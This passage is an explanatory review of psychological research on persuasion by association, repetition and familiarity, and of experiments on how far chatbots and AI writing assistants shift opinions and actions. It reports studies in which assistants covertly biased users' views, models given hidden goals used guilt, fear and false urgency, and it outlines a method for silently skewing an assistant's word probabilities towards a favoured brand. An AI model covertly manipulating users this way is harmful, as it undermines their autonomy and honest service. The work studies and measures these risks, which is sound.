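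*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a richer scenario and larger samples, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have recognized the driver as a local politician. A warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" reduced ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

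Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on emotion. The briefing describes a crime but names no culprit, and people dislike incomplete stories. If the only suspect comes from a fake video, they may keep him as the culprit because they have no alternative, which is a poor inference. The warning also described the accusation as only probably false, so some remaining suspicion was reasonable.

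None of these warning experiments included a written version, so they can't show that seeing a face mattered. Carter's confession and the witness's accusation both consist of words, and a transcript might have had the same effect. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people that compared video with text. Fake videos about sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for him or her, while text-only fakes did not. Videos the researchers made with ordinary editing did as much harm as AI-generated ones.

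In that experiment, unlike the one with Pelosi and Buma, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. The results may differ because of what the videos led people to believe. A scandal harms a politician because voters think it happened, and a correction can remove that belief. Few people believed that Pelosi had defended the rioters, so there was little false belief to correct. Some viewers may instead have come to associate an unpleasant feeling with her face, much as people can come to dislike a brand they keep seeing beside something disgusting.

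## Association, repetition and familiarity

Many advertisements repeatedly show a product beside something pleasant without giving a reason to buy it. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen alongside something pleasant, to like things that have become familiar, and to believe statements they have encountered before. In experiments these effects are small to moderate, and most depend on words and pictures that people can readily see. Some of the clearest evidence for AI systems comes from writing assistants. Their slanted suggestions changed users' opinions, though most users thought the suggestions were balanced.

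### Evaluative conditioning

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something, caused by repeatedly seeing it with something pleasant or unpleasant. *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unfamiliar soda brand that people like better after seeing it with a pleasant picture. A campaign group could try to make people dislike a councillor by always printing his photograph beside overflowing bins.

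In a much-cited 2001 experiment, Michael Olson and Russell Fazio asked people to play a security guard and watch a stream of words and images for particular targets. Among the items that seemed irrelevant, one Pokémon character always appeared with positive words and images, and another always appeared with negative ones. Afterwards, people preferred the character paired with positive items, even if they couldn't report the pairings.

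Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.58. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) describe research in which the effect increased with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, where people meet brands and politicians they already have opinions about. A review in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), lists its relevance to everyday life among the most important open questions.

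Psychologists disagree about whether people have to notice that two things are paired for conditioning to work. Some think the mind can link two things simply because they occur together. Others think people learn a proposition, such as "that character always comes with something nasty", which requires noticing the pairing. If conditioning works unnoticed, it may well influence people without their judging it at all.

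Olson and Fazio's experiment was the main evidence for unnoticed conditioning, so twelve laboratories repeated it with 1,478 people. Moran and colleagues reported the results in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021). They found a small effect among people who seemed unaware of the pairings on the original test of awareness, but no effect when they used three other tests.

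The original test asked people whether they had noticed anything odd or systematic, and classed them as aware only if they correctly described both pairings. Someone who remembered just the unpleasant character counted as unaware. In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) point out that this test excluded only 7.6 per cent of participants as aware, whereas the other tests excluded between 27 and 48 per cent. When they separated partly aware people from those who showed no awareness, the partly aware group accounted for the apparent effect.

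Even a perfect memory test could not show whether people had noticed a pairing, because they can notice it and then forget it. Experiments that prevent people from noticing are more informative. Kurdi and colleagues report that researchers have flashed images very briefly, shown them at the edge of vision or given people a demanding task at the same time, and have mostly found no conditioning. The result for demanding tasks is surprising if conditioning is supposed to work on people who aren't thinking.

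People can notice a pairing without accepting it as a reason. A resident may see that the leaflet always puts the councillor next to rubbish, think this unfair, and still feel a little colder towards him. The 2023 review also leaves open how much control people have over such effects once they have noticed the pairing. For visible images, this matters more than whether people are aware of the pairing.

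### Mere exposure

People can come to like something just by encountering it often, even if it isn't paired with anything pleasant. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people invented words, characters that looked Chinese, and photographs of men's faces, some once and others up to 25 times. People guessed that the words and characters shown more often had more favourable meanings, and they preferred the faces shown more often. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

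Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments in 1989 and found an average correlation of .26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a d of about 0.54. A 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with exposure at first and later falls, perhaps because people get bored. A common explanation for the initial rise is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for liking.

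Most of the experiments used things that people had no reason to care about. Outside a laboratory, repeated exposure usually also gives people information. A resident who sees "20 is plenty" on every lamp post may come to like the slogan, but she also learns that many of her neighbours support it, or at least that the campaign has money for posters.

### The illusory truth effect

Repetition also affects belief. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the 1977 experiment in which Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported this. In three sessions, people judged whether plausible statements were true. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Half of the statements in the second and third sessions were repeats. People rated these as truer each time,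 whether they were true or false.

The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easy a statement feels to take in. People find a statement easier to process when they have met it before, and they treat that ease as a sign of truth. A clear typeface has the same effect. Hassan and Barber explain that people may have learned this habit because fluency and truth often go together. The habit misleads them when the ease comes only from repetition. Hearing a claim five times from one neighbour is not evidence for it, though hearing it from five independent neighbours would be some evidence.

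Repetition increases people's belief in a proposition that they could dispute. But repetition adds no reason to believe it, so this increase is still non-propositional persuasion.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Several of their comparisons bear on whether people are assessing what they read:

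| Condition | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task with them, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People judged whether they were true | 0.10 |
| Something indicated at first that the statement was false | −0.18 |
| The statements were trivia or similar | 0.41 |
| The statements were news headlines | 0.17 |

Repetition had little effect on people who had judged whether the claim was true when they first encountered it. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, perhaps because it didn't tell people which ones to doubt. These findings come mostly from comparisons between studies, so other differences between the studies may partly explain them. But the advantage of judging truth early remained when Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies.

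Hassan and Barber tested how the number of repetitions affects belief. Participants rated how interesting they found obscure facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and a week later rated how true each one was. In the first experiment, facts that the 51 participants had already seen averaged 4.49 on a six-point truth scale, compared with 3.76 for new ones. Showing a fact up to nine times, or up to 27 in a second experiment, raised belief further, but the largest gain came from the second viewing and later gains kept shrinking.

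Knowing something about a subject doesn't fully protect people from finding repeated claims more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect among people who accept the scientific consensus. Psychologists debate whether repetition changes beliefs or just makes a sentence feel right when people rate it. *Illusory implications*, a 2025 paper, argues that incidental exposure to an idea can create a genuine belief.

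### Subliminal advertising

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to see. He said popcorn sales had risen by 57.5 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 per cent. He never produced proper data, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little to mean anything. Historians generally treat the result as a fabrication.

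Later researchers found much less. In *Subliminal influence on preferences*, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) paired images with sounds. The pairing changed how much people liked images shown for a full second, but in two experiments it did not change their liking for images shown too briefly for most people to see consciously. Some studies have found narrower effects. In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues found that flashing an iced tea's brand name made people more likely to choose that tea, but only if they were thirsty.

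Nothing in a chatbot's answer is subliminal in this sense, because the reader can see every word and could dispute many of them. She may not notice that the assistant always describes one brand as reliable, or may not know why it does, but she can still read each description. Comparing chatbots to Vicary's cinema leads people to look for hidden messages, when any influence would come from the visible text.

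### Recognizing persuasion

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. They argued that people learn over a lifetime what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When something in a message brings this knowledge to mind, people ask why the speaker chose it. For example, a shop assistant's compliment starts to look like a sales technique. People then tend to resist, though they can also recognize a tactic and go along with it.

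To suspect a persuader's motive, people need both a clue and some spare attention. In 2000 Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani asked people to judge a salesperson who flattered a customer. When the salesperson's motive was not obvious, people who only watched were more suspicious than those who played the customer and had a purchase to think about.

Repetition can lose its benefit when readers recognize it as an attempt to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which Koch and Zerback placed the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Repetition seemed to make the claim more believable, but it also led readers to suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief. In advertising, a 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found that labels on sponsored content helped people recognize it and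 lowered their opinion of the brand.

An assistant gives its user few such clues. A resident who picks up a leaflet headed "Slow Down Mill Road" expects it to be one-sided. If she asks a chatbot for the evidence on 20 mph speed limits, the answer seems like help she requested, and she has no obvious reason to ask who benefits from it. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Tang and colleagues in which people often overlooked advertisements embedded in a chatbot's answers. When a label pointed the advertisements out, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive.

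It can be reasonable to lower one's guard with an assistant. Someone who asks which phone to buy wants the answer to influence her, and searching every piece of good advice for a motive would be tiresome. Under the persuasion knowledge model, the problem arises when, for example, a phone company has paid for the recommendation and the user doesn't know, because she would have evaluated it differently if she had.

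### Advertisements made with AI

Meguellati and colleagues also compared advertisements made by people and by language models. In an initial study, 400 Americans chose GPT-3.5's one-line advertisements for an invented "Xphone" about as often as human ones, at 51 per cent of choices.

A later study with 800 Americans used complete advertisements. Language models wrote the text, the image generator Midjourney made the pictures, and one of the researchers, who had no training in advertising, picked the versions to use. Each participant saw a human advertisement and an AI one side by side and chose a favourite. Overall, 59.1 per cent chose the AI version. The share depended on the kind of appeal:

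| Appeal | Example of what it emphasizes | Chose the AI advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Expert endorsement | 63.0% |
| Consensus | Popularity with other users | 62.5% |
| Cognition | Logical product features | 59.5% |
| Scarcity | A limited offer | 51.5% |

These figures measure which of two advertisements people preferred after a single look. Nobody bought a phone, and no control group rated the Xphone without seeing an advertisement, so the study can't show that either version made anyone want the phone. Participants who preferred the AI versions often commented on their design, mentioning the colours and professional look.

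Meguellati and colleagues attribute the weak result for scarcity to persuasion knowledge. They argue that everybody recognizes "Act now!" as a sales trick, so better execution doesn't help. This is plausible, and some participants' comments support it, but the study did not vary how recognizable the trick was. The study also used only one pair of advertisements for each appeal, so the AI version for scarcity may have just been a weaker advertisement.

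Participants who correctly identified the AI advertisement were almost evenly divided, with 235 of the 467 having chosen it and 232 the human one, though the researchers report this as a win for AI. Among everyone else, 71.5 per cent had chosen the AI version. Recognizing it may have put people off, but the researchers asked participants to identify it after they had chosen, so some may have guessed that the advertisement they liked less was made by AI.

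### Associations over many conversations

A person sees an advertisement for a few seconds but may consult the same assistant every day. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how a company could use this. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. A company that runs an assistant can alter these probabilities without retraining the model:

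new probability of a word ∝ old probability × exp(λ × score)

The score measures how much the company favours the word, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The sign ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the assistant would otherwise name Brand A in a quarter of its answers about laptops, and the adjustment doubles Brand A's weight, its share becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40 per cent. The assistant still names rivals, and any single answer looks ordinary.

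Camargo suggests that the same method could attach words such as "reliable" to a favoured brand, or bring up its competitors' faults more often. In politics, an assistant could habitually discuss regulation in terms of consumer protection or compliance costs without stating anything false. The paper is conceptual, with illustrative numbers and no experiments on people, and it doesn't show that any company does this. Training could also produce similar habits without anyone intending them.

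Laboratory findings suggest that repetition can make a statement seem truer even when the wording changes. In Ye and colleagues' data, reworded statements had at least as large an effect as exact repeats, although only 16 of the 366 estimates tested this. An assistant that keeps making the same point in new words may therefore make it seem truer, and users may be less likely to notice the repetition. That could matter because, as *The Trajectory of Truth* explains, people may discount a claim's feeling of ease when they can see that it comes only from having met the claim before.

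The same findings suggest that repetition has a limited effect. Conditioning levels off after about 20 pairings, and the second encounter with a claim increases belief in it more than any later one, so a thousand conversations need not have a thousand times the effect of one. "Brand A is reliable" is also a claim, not just an association, and a user who believes it because the assistant is usually right is relying on testimony, which is a normal way to learn. To show conditioning or illusory truth, researchers would have to find an effect beyond that trust.

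Repeated contact with a biased system can change people's judgement even when the system gives no reasons. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at sets of 12 faces and decided whether each set was more sad or more happy. They then saw an algorithm's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, they switched about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and working with a biased algorithm increased their own bias. Judging faces at a glance is very different from holding a political opinion, and participants knew the algorithm had been trained for the task, so they had some reason to defer to it.

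### Biased writing suggestions

An assistant that finishes people's sentences is even harder to recognize as a persuader. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, mostly at Cornell University, tested such assistants in two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. Some wrote alone. Others wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and participants could press the tab key to accept it. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then rated their opinion of standardized testing on a five-point scale, with questions on other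 topics mixed in to disguise the purpose of the study.

People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. That difference is more than a tenth of the scale's range and several times the shift that GPT-4's messages produced in the study by Argyle and colleagues, though the topics and designs differ. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them may be enough to change opinions. This evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison because participants chose whether to accept suggestions.

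In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance, then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move.

Most participants didn't notice the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. An earlier experiment by members of the same team had a similar result. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman explains that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". However, the researchers asked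 participants after they had written the essay, and people who have been convinced by the suggestions will naturally think them reasonable. Failing to see the bias may therefore be partly a result of the persuasion and not a condition for it.

In the second experiment, warning people that the assistant was biased did not reliably reduce the shift in their opinions, whether the researchers warned them beforehand or immediately afterwards. This fits poorly with a simple version of the persuasion knowledge model, in which people resist once they know that someone is trying to influence them. Perhaps a general warning doesn't help a writer recognize the slant in a particular sentence, especially one she was about to finish anyway.

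The suggestions may have persuaded writers partly through the arguments they contained. One completed the words "In my view" with a statement that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which a writer could find convincing. The group that read the same arguments as a list changed their opinions less, so the way the arguments were presented made a difference. But this does not rule out persuasion by argument, because people may skim a list and think more about a suggestion that appears just when they are looking for something to say.

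Williams-Ceci offers several explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the essay may make points on one side come to mind first when they are asked for a view. The last explanation is the only one in which people are clearly still weighing arguments, though from a biased sample. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

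The team wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each suggestion. Research on illusory truth suggests it might, since people are better protected by judging a claim when they first see it than by a general warning. Naaman himself asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

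## What current evaluations of AI persuasion measure

The main experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people's opinions move, which includes any effect of stories, metaphors and pictures as well as arguments. But they rarely show which of these caused the change. They have tested stories and vivid imagery only by instructing a chatbot to use them, and have hardly tested metaphors or pictures at all.

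### The standard experiment

Suppose researchers want to know how well a chatbot can persuade people to support the lower speed limit on Mill Road. They first ask each participant how strongly she agrees with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to talk with a model instructed to persuade them. The others form a control group, which either has no conversation or chats with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the question again, and the model's effect is the difference between the two groups' final opinions, usually adjusted for each person's first answer.

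This design measures efficacy, which is how much a model's outputs change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour compared with a control group. A resident who moves from 40 to 52 adds the same 12 points to the result whether the injury figures convinced her, she pictured Joan Doyle on the kerb or she liked the chatbot's politeness. The result therefore includes any non-propositional persuasion but doesn't separate it from other influences, so a large effect is not evidence that anyone evaluated an argument.

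*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven experiments that compared models with human communicators, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness on average (g = 0.02). Most of the experiments measured opinions, intentions or choices, but one measured how effective people found a message. Only Chu and Liu's test of GPT-4 was about stories.

### Telling a model to tell stories

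Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the standard design on a very large scale. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The others asked it to:

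- present facts and evidence
- tell compelling stories and share personal experiences
- show that other people agree
- appeal to the person's own moral values ("moral reframing")
- draw out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament
- choose freely among all of these.

The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with the control group, and the information prompt moved them by 10.60. A direct comparison that pooled the experiments put the information prompt 2.29 points ahead of the basic one (interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, so storytelling can have beaten it by no more than that, and it trailed the information prompt by at least 0.9 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which both have a good record in human campaigning, did worse than the basic prompt.

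This experiment is a fair test of whether a campaigner should tell a chatbot to use stories, but a poorer test of how well stories themselves persuade. A prompt changes what a model emphasizes, but a model given the basic prompt can still use an anecdote, and one told to give facts can still use a metaphor, such as calling crime a virus. The researchers counted the factual claims in every conversation but not the stories or metaphors, so the storytelling group may have received only slightly more narrative than the other groups.

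The differences between prompts are also small compared with their shared effect. A model given no particular strategy still moved people by more than 8 points. Comparing prompts shows what adds another point or two, but doesn't explain most of the effect.

A chatbot is also not an ideal storyteller. The prompt asked it to share personal experiences, which it doesn't have, and the consent form warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. A resident might well discount a chatbot's claim that it had a narrow escape on Mill Road.

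*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with crowd workers, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, who all typed to strangers through the same chat window. The models were more persuasive than every group, by 4.1 to 8.2 points. The humans had their own experiences to draw on, and after 71 per cent of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the category combines storytelling with listening, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stories.

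### What a count of claims can show

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the models' persuasive power came mainly from information. They had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and on a sample its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = .87). Prompts that produced more claims on average also persuaded more, as measured by average opinion afterwards (r = .76), and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Similar patterns appeared across models and training methods. One version of GPT-4o, which was among the most persuasive models, made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with another prompt.

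The interval for that correlation is wide, from .05 to .99, because the analysis compares only eight prompts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, which here could be almost none or nearly all. The interval for the gain per claim is much narrower (0.23 to 0.38), so there is good evidence of a link. It is still uncertain how much of the difference between prompts comes from something else.

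A narrower interval would still not identify the cause. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not claims, and a prompt that asks for facts can also lead the model to write more, name more authorities and sound more confident. Any of these could persuade readers. Stories contain claims too. A fact-checker could look into whether a van came round the bend in March, so counting claims doesn't cleanly separate a list of figures from a vivid account of one morning.

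Even if the claims persuaded people, those people may not have evaluated them. The number of arguments can itself be a peripheral cue, since someone who isn't following closely may assume that a case with twenty points in its favour is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility in their comparison with experts. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied (r = .05).

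These participants either barely assessed whether the claims were true or assessed it badly, perhaps because they had no time to look things up during a nine- or fourteen-minute chat. They may still have considered whether the claims, if true, supported the policy. Or they may have reasoned, as Kruglanski and Thompson would expect, that a partner that offered so many facts probably knew the subject.

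The models sent far more claims than the human persuaders did, and far more quickly, but one result counts against the idea that this quantity overwhelmed participants. If it had, they would have scrutinized the claims less, and attitudes formed with little scrutiny should fade faster. When researchers contacted the participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Both effects had mostly worn off, but at least as large a share of the models' effect remained.

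An experiment in the same project comes closer to isolating the role of information. The researchers limited some models to the pace of elite debaters, roughly 50 words a message with a wait of about a minute and a half. The models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left them level with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well their partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat dropped by about half as much.

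That pattern is consistent with the claim that information matters most. But a word limit leaves less room for everything, and Joan Doyle's story would have nearly filled a message.

### When the information prompt fails

The advantage of information did not reappear when other researchers looked for it in newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people, on a $15 minimum wage and on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Each chatbot had either a plain instruction to persuade or an information prompt, which in the first experiment was the same one that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. Averaged over the models, the information prompt brought no gain. The second experiment, in which every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, produced these increases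 in the share of people on the chatbot's side, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These figures count people who changed sides, not points on a scale. The most striking result is the loss for GPT-5. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 had a smaller loss of 4.4 points with the information prompt, while the Claude and Grok models each gained less than one point. Perhaps newer models supply plenty of facts without being asked, or perhaps the prompt displaces something that GPT-5 does better without it.

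Chen and colleagues searched the conversations for persuasive strategies without deciding in advance what to look for. They gave GPT-5 mini batches of conversations from two conditions at a time, such as GPT with and without the information prompt, and had it generate possible explanations for why one condition had been more persuasive. They merged these explanations into ten strategies, including citing sources and numbers, appealing to moral values, building rapport and calling for action. None of the ten is storytelling, metaphor or imagery. They then used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations for each strategy. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring a state representative, had the strongest link with changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had almost none.

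The absence of stories from the list is weak evidence that they don't matter, because comparing conditions will miss a habit that all the models share. If every chatbot illustrated its case with a story about a struggling café owner, that story couldn't explain any difference between them. The researchers also acknowledge that cause and effect may be reversed. A chatbot may suggest ringing a representative only after the user has started to agree, in which case the change of opinion caused the strategy.

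The pictures in these experiments appeared in the human-made material, not in the AI output. In the immigration part of the first experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video, which raised support by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 points for the chatbots. This is not evidence that text persuades better than images, because a chat of about seven turns also differs from a short video in length, interactivity and amount of content.

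Another approach is to remove the facts and measure how much persuasion remains. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hause Lin and colleagues told a model not to use facts or evidence. The model became less persuasive, which Lin's team treated as a sign that facts matter. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model perform worse in general. The ban also leaves many arguments in place. For example, "It's unfair to make children dodge traffic so that drivers can save a minute" contains no statistic, but a reader can still dispute it.

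### Opinions and signatures

Almost all of these results concern what people say they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, a model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition or child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates. The control group talked to a model about an unrelated subject, such as recycling, before getting the same chance to sign.

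The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each. The information prompt was among the best at raising support for the petitions, as the earlier research would predict, but it was the worst at getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. A combined prompt, which let the model mix all the strategies, produced the largest increase (23.7 points), followed by a prompt that helped people plan when and how to sign (21.2) and one that led them through a series of growing commitments (20.6).

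For one of the eight strategies, "emotional activation", the model's instructions were to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid imagery, by imagining other people's situations and by presenting the issue as an injustice. This strategy ranked below the top three and above information, so it increased signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. That is at most 4.4 points more than information, and chance alone could produce a gap of about four with groups of this size. People generally reported that each strategy had its intended psychological effect, so the emotional prompt probably did stir feelings. As with the letters from the future, stronger feelings did not bring a clearly larger effect on the main outcome.

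Even a clear win could not have been attributed to imagery alone, because the prompt also asked for two other techniques, and "this is unjust" is a claim that people can dispute. The combined prompt's 7.5-point lead over information is better established, but the combined prompt allowed the model to use facts as well as vivid descriptions and step-by-step plans.

Even the least effective of the eight strategies produced a gain of 16 points, so what they had in common seems to have mattered more than their differences. Every model talked about the cause and had instructions to get a signature, while the control group discussed something else. Much of the effect may therefore come from raising the subject and asking people to sign, rather than from using stories or facts.

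Hackenburg and colleagues argue that attitudes and behaviour respond to different mechanisms. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in their first experiment, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = .05). Across the eight strategies in the second, the correlation was .18. Groups that felt they had learned more tended to change their attitudes more (r = .87 and .85), but they did not tend to sign more (r = −.15 and −.16).

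With so few groups, though, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence. The approximate intervals are −.47 to .55 for the first figure and −.60 to .79 for the second. Error in each group's result would also hide a real relationship. The reversal in the information prompt's ranking is stronger evidence because the researchers planned that comparison before the second experiment.

They also offer an explanation that has little to do with form. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. Someone who already thinks Mill Road is dangerous has little to learn from the injury figures. She lacks a reason to sign today, which a concrete plan or a direct request may give her.

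Facts can change behaviour when they are about the action itself. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 tell people what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, then gave them the chance to donate part of a £1 bonus. The model raised donations by 21 pence a person compared with the control group. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years, raised them by about 7 pence. The model used only this one strategy, so a moving story about a single child might have done better or worse. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.

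### Counting manipulative cues

Besides efficacy, an evaluation can measure propensity, which is how often a model's outputs contain a given persuasive feature. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on the topics of public policy, investments and health supplements.

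A third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and that the researchers had told not to deceive anyone. The rest read a set of cards with one-sided information. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that labels the outputs of another, then searched the public policy conversations for eight cues:

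- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making the person doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

Akbulut and colleagues chose these after consulting experts about the main threats to people's ability to deliberate. The list doesn't include stories, metaphors or imagery. If a chatbot told the story of Joan Doyle's near-miss darkly enough, the judge would probably flag it as an appeal to fear. A heart-warming story about a street where children can play again would pass, however persuasive it was. That is reasonable in a test for manipulation, since a warm story need not be manipulative, but it means a low score doesn't measure how much a model persuades by other non-argumentative means.

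With explicit instructions, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8 per cent without them. Yet in public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or got people to act. In the other two subjects, explicit instructions helped on some measures. In finance, for example, they made the model better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.

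The researchers also checked whether beliefs changed more often in conversations with a given cue than in those without it. Belief change was less common when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more common when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The model chose when to appeal to fear and guilt, and it may have done so when someone was already resisting. That would produce a negative association with persuasion even if the appeals helped a little, so the association doesn't show that they backfire. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to randomly choose which conversations contain an appeal to fear.

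The choice of control group also affects what the efficacy results mean. The control group read cards containing arguments, so the results compare a persuasive chatbot with persuasive text rather than with no intervention. In the health studies, the cards were invented testimonials presented as reviews by other users, which are a modest kind of story. These cards worked unusually well, and the model without explicit instructions strengthened beliefs less often than they did.

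Akbulut and colleagues note that all their conversations were in text and suggest that others test audio and video. They treat a model's tendency to manipulate as a harm whether or not the manipulation succeeds. DeepMind reports such results under the framework that contains its risk thresholds.

### Weak influence or an unfavourable test

The simplest interpretation of these results is that non-propositional persuasion is weak, at least in conversation. Instructing models to tell stories made them little or no more persuasive, human persuaders who relied on stories and listening did no better than those who relied on facts, and tripling the rate of manipulative cues made no clear difference on public policy topics. This fits the earlier meta-analyses of health messages, in which stories beat factual messages by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

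The other interpretation is that these experiments suit facts unusually well. A language model can produce more relevant facts in a minute than any human, but in a text chat it can use little else to persuade, since it can't show images, lower its voice or play music. When Wittenberg and colleagues compared political videos with full transcripts, watching was about twice as persuasive as reading, so a text-only test could miss a sizeable part of what a system with video could do. The experiments also measure opinions, the outcome on which information does best, and its advantage disappeared when researchers counted signatures instead.

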